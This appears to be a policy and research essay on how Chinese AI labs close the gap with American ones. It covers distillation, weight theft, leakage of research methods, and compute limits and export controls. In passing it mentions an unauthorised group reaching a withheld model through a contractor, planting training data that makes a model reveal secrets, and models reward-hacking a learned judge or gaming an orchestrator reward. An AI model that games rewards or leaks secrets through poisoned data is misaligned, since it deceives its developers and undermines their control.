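The testers also may not have drawn out the Chinese models' full abilities. AISI says it did no special tuning for open models and probably underestimated them slightly. Test settings can change results a lot. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that take experts 3.1 hours when its budget was two million tokens, and on tasks that take them 10.5 hours when its budget was ten million. *How far behind are open models* shows a wider gap on private tests, so a cyber index with more private tests than a general index would also show a longer lag.

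Withholding may also have had a real effect that this test misses, because the restrictions didn't completely cut rivals off from useful outputs. Z.ai had other models to learn hacking from, and an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April. If every American developer had successfully blocked hacking requests, Z.ai might have needed longer.

The results are consistent with withheld outputs adding about a month to the lag, or nothing. They are evidence against the claim that Chinese developers would fall years behind without American outputs, at least for a skill they can train by letting a model attempt attacks and checking whether they work. Developers could depend more on American outputs for skills that are harder to check automatically.

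### Theft of a withheld model

A rival that can't query a model loses the easiest way to learn from it. It can still develop the same ability itself, but theft becomes the main way to get the model itself. A rival that stole Mythos Preview in the first week of April could have had the model's ability to write exploits about four months before GLM-5.3 came out, and on Epoch AI's index the advantage would have lasted more than six months. Securing the weights preserves those months of lead, plus any time between the end of training and the announcement.

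Filters on a public model similarly make theft more attractive, because a thief who ran a stolen copy without them would immediately have the model's full ability. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the 76.2% average reflects what the models can do rather than what a customer can get from them.

To keep a withheld model out of reach, a developer has to control who uses it and watch what approved users do, as well as secure the weights. The group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor needed only access to the running model, not its weights. A rival with the same access for long enough could collect the outputs that Anthropic had meant to keep from it.

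A lead of months matters more in hacking than one would infer from a general capability score, because defenders can use it to repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Each flaw stays closed once users install the repair. A thief who stole the weights at the start of Project Glasswing could have tried to exploit flaws that the participants had not yet found.

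## How research methods spread through papers, observation and people

Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and nobody has shown that it had that model's weights or outputs. Z.ai still needed methods for training such a model. Securing weights doesn't stop methods from reaching rivals, because they spread through published papers, what a product reveals about how it works, and people who change employers.

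### How a better method adds to computing power

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from 2026, measures methods by the computing power they save. If a new technique reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute, a developer that knows it can train as if it had three times as many chips. Researchers call the result effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

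A lead in methods therefore works like a larger data centre. Suppose methods improve by a factor g each year and a rival's methods are d months old. The leader's advantage in effective compute is

(leader's training compute ÷ rival's training compute) × g^(d/12).

If the leader and its rival have the same number of chips, the rival's methods are six months behind, and methods improve threefold a year, the leader has about 1.7 times the rival's effective compute. If methods improve tenfold a year, it has 3.2 times as much.

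A single technique can also be converted into months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the growth of training compute for frontier models at about fivefold a year and progress in methods at about threefold, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold. At that pace, a technique that multiplies effective compute by m is worth

12 × ln(m) ÷ ln(15) months,

or about five months for a threefold gain and ten for a tenfold one. Epoch AI lists an estimate of roughly tenfold for the first reasoning models, based on science and mathematics benchmarks. A developer that never learned to train such models would have been some ten months behind on those tasks for that reason alone, which is longer than most estimates of the whole Chinese lag.

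### Estimates of progress in methods

Methods have improved quickly for more than a decade, but published estimates of the yearly gain range from about threefold to sixtyfold. The usual starting point is a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an almost threefold drop each year.

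That paper covers only pre-training, so it misses what developers have since gained from reasoning and other later stages. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is a particular problem for studying leads because it rules out any developer having better methods than another.

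Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the yearly gain at about sixfold. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C for each model, and assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the model's training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared larger and smaller Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

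The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only three generations of Llama with four models each. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold using only the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using only the Llama 3.1 models. The full range runs from a factor of 1, which would mean that methods had not improved, to a factor of 50.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The estimate measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing score falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower knows from the start that the goal is achievable and can distill a model that already has the ability.

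The MIRI researcher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each score, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast that compute fell. The median line falls 16-fold a year. The weighted average is almost 60-fold a year, but it would be about 25-fold without one line that falls about 30,000-fold. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

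A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Both problems would make catch-up look faster than it is. The critic disagreed more with the method than with the likely answer, and still expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, to fall about thirteenfold within a year.

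Epoch AI's essay gives a personal best guess of tenfold for all stages of training combined. The table's last column converts each estimate into the saving after six months, roughly how far Chinese developers lag behind.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range | Gain over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 1.7 |
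| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 | 2.4 |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10 | 2–50 | 3.2 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 | 4–8 |

(The range for the 2024 paper comes from a later recalculation with newer data, and MIRI's range belongs to the overall guess of 20.)

These estimates don't separate new algorithms from better data. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the gain, since developers now filter their training text carefully and generate much of it with other models. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the original training compute. MIRI's figures include gains from copying outputs in this way, so adding a separate estimate for distillation would count the same months twice.

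### Old insights and the scale they need

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that progress comes from a steady supply of new techniques. It compares modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes of training run. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10¹⁵ calculations to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.

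The gains from all the techniques the paper counts come to about 3,360-fold when extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of that on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 350-fold. Most of the rest comes from better balancing model size against the amount of training text, known as the Chinchilla result. The exact multiples are very uncertain because the paper's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations, while its conclusions concern runs of 10²³.

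If the general picture is right, a rival already has most of the accumulated progress. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in 2022. A leading laboratory can still keep only its more recent progress secret. A rival with less computing power also gains less from the same insight, because it can't train at the scale where the insight helps most.

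Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. This helps the leader, which can run more of those tests. It also makes the results worth stealing, because a rival that learns which technique worked at full scale doesn't have to test the ones that failed.

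### What makes an insight leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their 2026 report for RAND largely on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten of them in person, and the team later interviewed eight. The report lists 44 ways to obtain an insight without permission, from bribery to tampering with the open-source software a laboratory uses. Six of them have no counterpart in RAND's work on weights:

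- drawing an insight out of someone in conversation
- getting it from a former employee
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- planting training data that later makes a model give secrets away.

Nearly all the participants were security specialists and only one was an AI researcher, so their judgment is more useful on how secrets leak than on how much a particular secret is worth. The report does not try to estimate a secret's value.

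Four properties of an insight affect how easily it escapes:

| Property | Easier to lose | Easier to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A trick that takes a few sentences to explain | A training system of tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Many engineers need it for their work | A small research team holds it |
| Medium | It appears in code, slides, messages and memory | It exists in a few controlled places |
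| Observability | The product's behaviour gives it away | It leaves no visible trace in the product |

A rival also gains more from an insight if it works on many kinds of model, and if it will be a long time before others discover it or something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years.

Valuable ideas are not much easier to keep secret than other ideas. Attention, the transformer's central idea, lets a model weigh every word in a passage against every other. It is among the most valuable ideas in the field, yet workshop participants thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

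Dean estimates in his forecast for *AI 2027* that a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes to steal a model within a month, but only about 1 kilobyte (170 words) to take a useful share of that month's secrets. He calls this a difference of "around a million times", though his figures give two billion. Limits on how fast data can leave a building are a main defence for weights, but they are useless for secrets this small. Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get them.

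Unlike a stolen model, which works at once, a stolen method produces nothing until someone trains a model with it, but it can then improve every model that follows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. A rival that had learned it before publication would have gained no model, but it could have made all its later models much more useful. A rival needs its own chips, data and capable engineers to exploit such a secret, and large Chinese developers have all three to some degree.

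Protecting insights against a leading state would disrupt research more than protecting weights does. The report's highest level of protection includes a ban on remote work on the protected insights, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Researchers on the most sensitive projects could work on only one of them, although AI research often advances by combining ideas from several. The experts who wanted such measures and those who stressed the disruption mostly agreed that the threat was real and that the measures would disrupt research, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

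### Papers

For years, laboratories published their best ideas. Almost all the examples of important insights in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' appendix are published papers, many of them from Google and OpenAI. From such papers, a Chinese developer could learn about the transformer, ways to spread a training run over thousands of chips, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word and so cost less to run. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which is a mixture-of-experts transformer.

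Ideas have also moved in the other direction. In 2017 OpenAI published proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that developers later used to train chatbots. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well the model will do, and the training program compares each answer's score with that prediction. The critic takes up a lot of memory and computing power. In February 2024, DeepSeek described a version that works without a critic in a paper on mathematical reasoning.

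In DeepSeek's version, called group relative policy optimisation, the model answers the same problem several times. The program gives each answer i a score rᵢ and compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets two right, with correct answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0. The group's average score, which is used in place of a critic's estimate, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

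DeepSeek used this method to train R1, and American researchers then adopted it. The Allen Institute for AI used it for its own open models in early 2025. The idea had passed from a Californian company to a Chinese one and back to the United States in improved form, without any theft.

The leading American laboratories have largely stopped publishing the methods behind their best models, while DeepSeek still publishes many of its own. American developers can therefore read DeepSeek's work without giving much back. Dean expected this imbalance to last as long as Chinese developers were behind, because a follower has few secrets that would help the leader and gains from sharing ideas with other companies at home.

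Chinese developers' lag has not clearly grown since 2024, even though American developers publish less about their methods. If papers had been the main thing keeping Chinese developers close, the lag should have grown. Chinese developers may have replaced the missing papers with distillation, their own research or stolen secrets, but the lag alone can't show which.

### What a product reveals

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without publishing the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from customers. But it announced that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that its results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. Anyone could test the model and confirm that it solved harder problems than its predecessors.

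Most of the techniques behind large-scale reinforcement learning on long reasoning were already public. In 2021, OpenAI researchers published work on training a model to check solutions to math problems, and in 2022, Google researchers showed that models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. Other developers lacked proof that using such training at large scale was worth the cost. MIRI calls the benefit of such proof a "proof-of-concept effect".

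Learning from a rival's product which idea works can save a developer months of testing. Suppose a developer has ten promising ideas, only one of which will work at full scale, and each test occupies its main cluster of chips for a month. If it tests them in random order, it will take 5.5 months on average to find the right one. If a rival's product reveals the right idea, it will take one month. The example simplifies real research, in which a developer can run small tests in parallel and a good idea can fail because of a mistake, but the saving is largest where tests need the most computing time.

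DeepSeek offered a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with the weights and a paper on the method. For one version, DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning directly to its pre-trained model, using problems whose answers a program could check. The paper also described two approaches that had not worked, so later developers could skip them. One was to have another model grade each step of the reasoning, and the other was to have the model search through a branching tree of possible solutions.

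R1 reproduced the most important advance of the time, the reasoning model. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study in late 2025 was a reasoning model. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have underestimated that year's progress.

Observation alone does not explain how quickly DeepSeek replicated the approach behind o1-preview. DeepSeek had published its version of reinforcement learning seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so it was already working on the problem. Epoch AI attributes the quick catch-up to fast general progress in methods, and says distillation probably helped too. DeepSeek had the idea working within about ten weeks of the release, but needed another six months to match o1-preview on the SemiAnalysis composite.

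*Situational Awareness* gives a historical example of how secrecy can hold back a rival before there is a product. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor and, at Leo Szilard's urging, did not publish the result. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project had nothing to check his result against and chose heavy water instead, which the essay calls a decisive mistake.

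AI companies can hide the fact that a technique works only while they keep the resulting model to themselves. Once they sell the model, every customer can see that the technique works, even if nobody outside knows the details. While a model is used only internally, good weight security helps keep the secret, because a thief could learn from the weights what the model can do and something about how its developer built it. But the people who work with the model also know that the technique works, and some of them will eventually take other jobs.

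### People

The experts at the RAND workshop worried more about secrets leaking through people than through any other route. They thought even the least skilled and worst-funded attackers could learn secrets from former employees or by deceiving current ones. In many cases secrets leak without an attacker, because an employee says too much at a conference or over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that technical controls can't prevent this.

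Researchers who move to a competitor cannot legally take documents or code, but they still remember which experiments worked. California, where most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in 2025 for its new superintelligence laboratory.

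Such moves may be one reason why the American companies stay so close to one another. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025, from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of each other on their scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so that gap equals a little over four months of progress. The companies also buy similar chips, read the same papers and study each other's products, so their similar results don't prove that staff carried methods from one company to another.

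People bring knowledge that papers leave out. A paper describes the technique that worked, usually in its final form. It seldom explains how to tell on the third day that a training run is going wrong, which settings the team tried first, or how the team wrote thousands of graded tasks that a model couldn't cheat on. Scholars call this tacit knowledge because people can use it without having written it down. RAND's interviewers separately noted how much it helps to know what does not work.

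Some of this knowledge is very expensive to acquire. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many techniques "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Someone who has watched such techniques fail in large runs can spare a new employer the cost of repeating them. Figures for DeepSeek suggest how large that cost can be. DeepSeek said in its V3 report that the widely quoted $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1.6 billion on servers, although it also needs them for customers and for other models.

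Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had broad access to its methods in 2024 and could probably reproduce them from memory, and that the number would reach about 2,000 in 2026. He also assumed that 0.5% of them were passing secrets to China in 2024, rising to a peak of 1% in 2026, which would mean five people at first and 20 at the peak. The starting rate is roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. It is a guess from one historical case, but it shows why reducing the number of people with access matters. In his forecast, the company cuts that number to 200 and then to about 100 in 2027, once AI systems do most of the research.

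In the best-known criminal case, the American government charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in March 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. According to the indictment, as quoted in *Situational Awareness*, he copied material from Google's source files into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The essay adds that Google probably had the best security of any AI lab at the time, and that Ding attracted suspicion only after becoming involved with start-ups in China.

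The case concerns files, which leave a record when someone copies them, whereas what researchers say or remember usually leaves none. Prosecutions therefore reveal the careless thefts, and their number is a poor measure of how much leaks in total. Recruitment by Chinese companies is also hard to judge from the outside. *Situational Awareness* repeats a story from its writer's friends that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, wrote to almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper and offered them senior jobs. This is hearsay, and even if true, it doesn't show how many accepted.

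### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding secrets first

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories should protect their research secrets immediately, even before their weights, because they were already inventing the methods that would produce far more capable systems a few years later.

He based his estimate of what was at stake on the historical rate of progress in methods, about threefold a year. He expected American laboratories to move years ahead of everyone else if they could keep their secrets, a lead he considered worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips might raise the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories about threefold. He also thought AI developers would soon run short of training text, and that China would be stuck, however many chips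 it had, without new methods such as reinforcement learning, which he saw as the only way to overcome the shortage.

In June 2024, Situational Awareness predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. It treats such a leak as the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

Aschenbrenner was right about which methods would matter. Three months after his essay, o1-preview made reinforcement learning central to AI development, and China had a working version by January 2025, earlier than he had predicted. He was also right to treat 2024's weights as less important. Anyone can now download models much better than GPT-4, but developers still build on the methods behind o1.

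His estimate of the size of the lead has held up less well. If better methods triple effective compute each year, a tenfold advantage takes about 2.1 years to build from methods alone, and a hundredfold advantage takes 4.2 years. Even if they increase it tenfold each year, those advantages take one year and two years. Chinese developers have been about six months behind, which at these rates is an advantage of 1.7 to 3.2 times, about the same as his figure for export controls. The six months can't all be due to methods, since Chinese developers also have fewer chips. A developer that reaches the same level six months later with much less computing power may have methods nearly as good as the leader's.

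Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead is small because the secrets leaked, as he had warned. The public record can't rule this out, and Toner thinks stolen research secrets have helped China at least as much as distillation. But for reasoning models, legal routes explain much of what happened. OpenAI announced the general approach itself, the component techniques were in published papers, and DeepSeek already had its own research under way. Tighter security at OpenAI would have protected the details of its method, and DeepSeek might have needed longer to match o1-preview, but it would still have known that the approach worked.

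Aschenbrenner argued that secrecy is feasible because trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He believed that only a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough. One weakness of the comparison is that an AI company lets competitors test its finished model, while a trading firm doesn't sell them the results of its methods. Dean's figure of 1,000 people with broad access suggests that the laboratories would have to reorganise thoroughly before only a few dozen people held each secret.

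He accepted that security would slow research, but argued that working at 90% of full speed was better than having everything stolen. A 10% slowdown sets the leader back about 1.2 months a year, so secrecy is worthwhile if it delays rivals by more than that. It probably would for a training technique that leaves no trace in the product, but if customers can recognise an idea as soon as the model goes on sale, the delay might be only the few months a competent rival needs to work out the details.

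Aschenbrenner ranked protecting secrets above protecting weights only for the time being. He expected weights to become critical once models could do AI research. A thief with enough chips could then use copies of a stolen model to rediscover the missing methods, so the secrets would not stay safe for long unless the weights were protected too.

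## Independent development and the limit set by computing power

A rival that got no weights, outputs or secrets from the leader would still have its own researchers and chips. The best Chinese laboratories have researchers good enough to invent methods that Americans then adopt, but they have far fewer chips than their American competitors. If nothing leaked, the shortage of computing power would probably be the main thing keeping them behind.

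### What Chinese laboratories have developed themselves

The most original part of DeepSeek's work on R1 was R1-Zero, the version it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pre-trained V3 model. Developers usually begin teaching a model to reason by showing it worked solutions. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, DeepSeek tried to avoid using worked solutions because they take a long time to collect.

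*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes two rewards used in this training, one for a correct answer and one for writing the reasoning between a pair of markers before answering. Neither depended on how good the reasoning was. DeepSeek did not train a second neural network to judge the answers because it found that a model may learn to exploit such a network's mistakes during long training, which researchers call reward hacking. A program that compares a number with an answer key is harder to exploit.

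As training went on, R1-Zero began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, about the same as an early version of OpenAI's o1. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. But R1-Zero mixed languages and its output was hard to read, so to make R1, DeepSeek added a small set of human-designed examples and alternated ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

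*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names the team members behind each idea. Junxiao Song proposed the version of reinforcement learning that needs no critic network, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding only the outcome leads a model to write long chains of reasoning. The team still had some outside help from OpenAI's announcement about o1, and probably from the ChatGPT text in DeepSeek-V3's training data.

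Moonshot's work on cooperating agents is more recent. A single agent that has to look up 100 companies works through them one at a time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a system called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator model divides such a task among sub-agents that work simultaneously. Moonshot trains the orchestrator with reinforcement learning and leaves the sub-agents unchanged. If it trained them all together, it couldn't tell from a wrong final answer whether the orchestrator had divided the work badly or a sub-agent had made a mistake.

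The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards sub-agents' completed tasks. Without r_parallel, the orchestrator tends to settle into doing everything itself. Without r_finish, it can collect rewards by creating crowds of sub-agents that accomplish nothing. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end of training only the result counts.

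Moonshot also limits the orchestrator's "critical steps", which it counts by adding the orchestrator's own steps at each stage to those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose a task needs ten searches of six steps each. A single agent takes 60 steps, but an orchestrator that spends one step assigning the searches to ten sub-agents takes only seven critical steps. If it gave five of the searches to one sub-agent, the count would rise to 31, so the orchestrator learns to divide work evenly.

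In Moonshot's tests of broad searches, the swarm cut the time by a factor of up to 4.5 and raised a combined measure of completeness and accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0%. K2.5 could direct up to 100 sub-agents, and K2.6 can direct up to 300, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. The swarm saves time but not necessarily computing power, since the agents in the example above still take 61 steps in total.

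Moonshot may not have been the first company to train an orchestrator in this way, since others could have done so without disclosing it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), an outside survey, found no other company in its sample that had disclosed such training. But OpenAI's Codex also runs agents in parallel, and OpenAI hasn't said how it trained them.

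Moonshot has also worked on getting more from each chip. It trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, a procedure for adjusting the weights. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Muon substantially outperformed the standard procedure in the company's earlier experiments with equal computing power. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims that K3 converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. Researchers have estimated a threefold yearly gain for pre-training, so if the claim is right, Moonshot has been improving its methods about as fast as the field as a whole. Some of the ideas came from others, however. K2's design, for example, resembles that of DeepSeek's V3.

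Some of the expertise also came from abroad. In an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Elly Rostoum notes that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google Brain and Meta before returning to Beijing. DeepSeek, by contrast, reportedly made a point of hiring researchers trained in China. Tighter security at American companies would not remove any of this expertise.

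### Why efficient methods don't cancel a shortage of chips

When DeepSeek released R1, many people concluded that clever methods had made large data centres less important. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had already explained why this doesn't follow. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a.

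Either improvement has two effects. The "access effect" lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" raises the performance that a given budget buys, which benefits the richest developers too.

Suppose a new ability requires a level of performance that nobody can yet afford. As efficiency improves, the developer with the largest budget reaches it first. After further improvements a medium-sized company can afford it, and eventually an individual can, but by then the largest developer has moved on to something better. The reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek published helped DeepSeek, but an American company could read the same paper and use the method on more chips.

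This basic argument assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets new methods at once, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens their advantage, but the advantage narrows when other developers can use published or stolen weights.

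A follower can also catch up if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more computing power helps little with that task. General-purpose AI has no comparable ceiling yet, though particular tasks may.

### A formula for the lag

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a shortage of chips would delay a rival. Let the leader have k times the rival's training compute, and let effective compute grow by a factor of g each year for both. The rival reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown k-fold, which takes

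lag in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g).

If each year training compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold, g is 15. A leader with ten times the compute is then about ten months ahead, and one with five times the compute is about seven months ahead. The table also includes two higher estimates of how fast methods improve.

| Leader's compute advantage (k) | Methods improve 3× a year (g = 15) | 6× a year (g = 30) | 10× a year (g = 50) |
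|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 25 | 14 months | 11 months | 10 months |

A large advantage in computing power gives a modest lead because the rival's effective compute grows so fast. If it grows 15-fold a year (g = 15), doubling the advantage k lengthens the lead by only about three months.

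The rival's methods may also be out of date, since without leaks it has to invent whatever the leader keeps secret. If its methods are six months old, the lag grows by about 2.4 months at g = 15, because methods account for only about 40% of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. If the leader also has ten times as much compute, the total lag is between 12 and 13 months.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that both developers put the same share of their chips into their best model, and that k and g stay constant. The lag depends on how fast the rival's compute grows, so it is longer if the rival's supply of chips grows more slowly than the leader's. A rival that has a tenth of the leader's compute and only doubles it each year needs about 15 months to reach the leader's present level,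 and by then the leader is further ahead than before.

### Comparison with the measured lags

The measured Chinese lag of about six months is shorter than the ten to 13 months that a tenfold compute advantage would give. Leaks could explain the difference. Distillation lets a rival spend less on training data and experiments, while papers, products and former employees reveal which methods work. The formula also leaves out the failed experiments that a follower avoids, which frees more of its chips for the final training run.

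But a difference in computing power might be enough to explain the gap. At g = 15, a six-month lag with equally good methods corresponds to a k of 3.9, or 7 if methods improve tenfold a year. A Chinese laboratory with a quarter or a seventh of its American competitor's training compute could therefore be six months behind without having taken anything.

Public benchmarks and release dates may also understate the lag. Correcting for either would bring the measured lag closer to the formula's result for k = 10. Estimating the contribution of leaks this way requires a good estimate of k, but published figures for the two countries' computing power vary widely.

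### The size of the compute gap

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Neither figure measures how many chips each country's developers have now. The Huawei comparison implies a k of 25, rising to 50, but only if China depended entirely on Huawei and America received everything Nvidia makes. In fact, Nvidia sells to the whole world, Chinese companies also use other domestic chips and Nvidia chips they already own, and American companies also use chips from Google and Amazon. The elevenfold estimate assumes tighter controls, so the present ratio is presumably lower. National totals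 can also mislead, because a frontier model depends on how many chips one laboratory can devote to it.

Comments from Chinese executives suggest a real shortage. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry that a lack of compute will leave them further behind, and one at a large Chinese cloud company called the impact of getting American chips "huge, really huge". But these accounts are secondhand, Anthropic wants stricter controls, and executives who want to buy Nvidia chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

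Moonshot's difficulties after releasing Kimi K3 are more direct evidence that computing power is a limit. Tom's Hardware reports that the company ran out of capacity to serve the model and put new subscribers on a waiting list. A source cited in the report said Chinese AI chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and took several months to arrive. Serving customers uses chips that could train new models, so high demand for one model can delay the next.

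### Export controls and the H200

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell Chinese companies the H200, a powerful chip from an older generation. The rule that followed in January limited shipments to China to half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, required independent testers to examine the chips in the United States, and imposed a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

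By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that they held off on buying them after guidance from Beijing. The Chinese government wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly feared that the H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities.

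Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. According to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China but did not explain why.

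China's compute shortage is therefore partly self-imposed. If the Chinese government decided it was dangerously far behind, it could admit the chips in Hong Kong at once, and k would fall without any change in American policy.

### Chips abroad

Chinese developers also use advanced American chips outside China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Export controls covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

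Other cases may have been illegal. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. An American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Deccan Herald notes that this could be an export violation.

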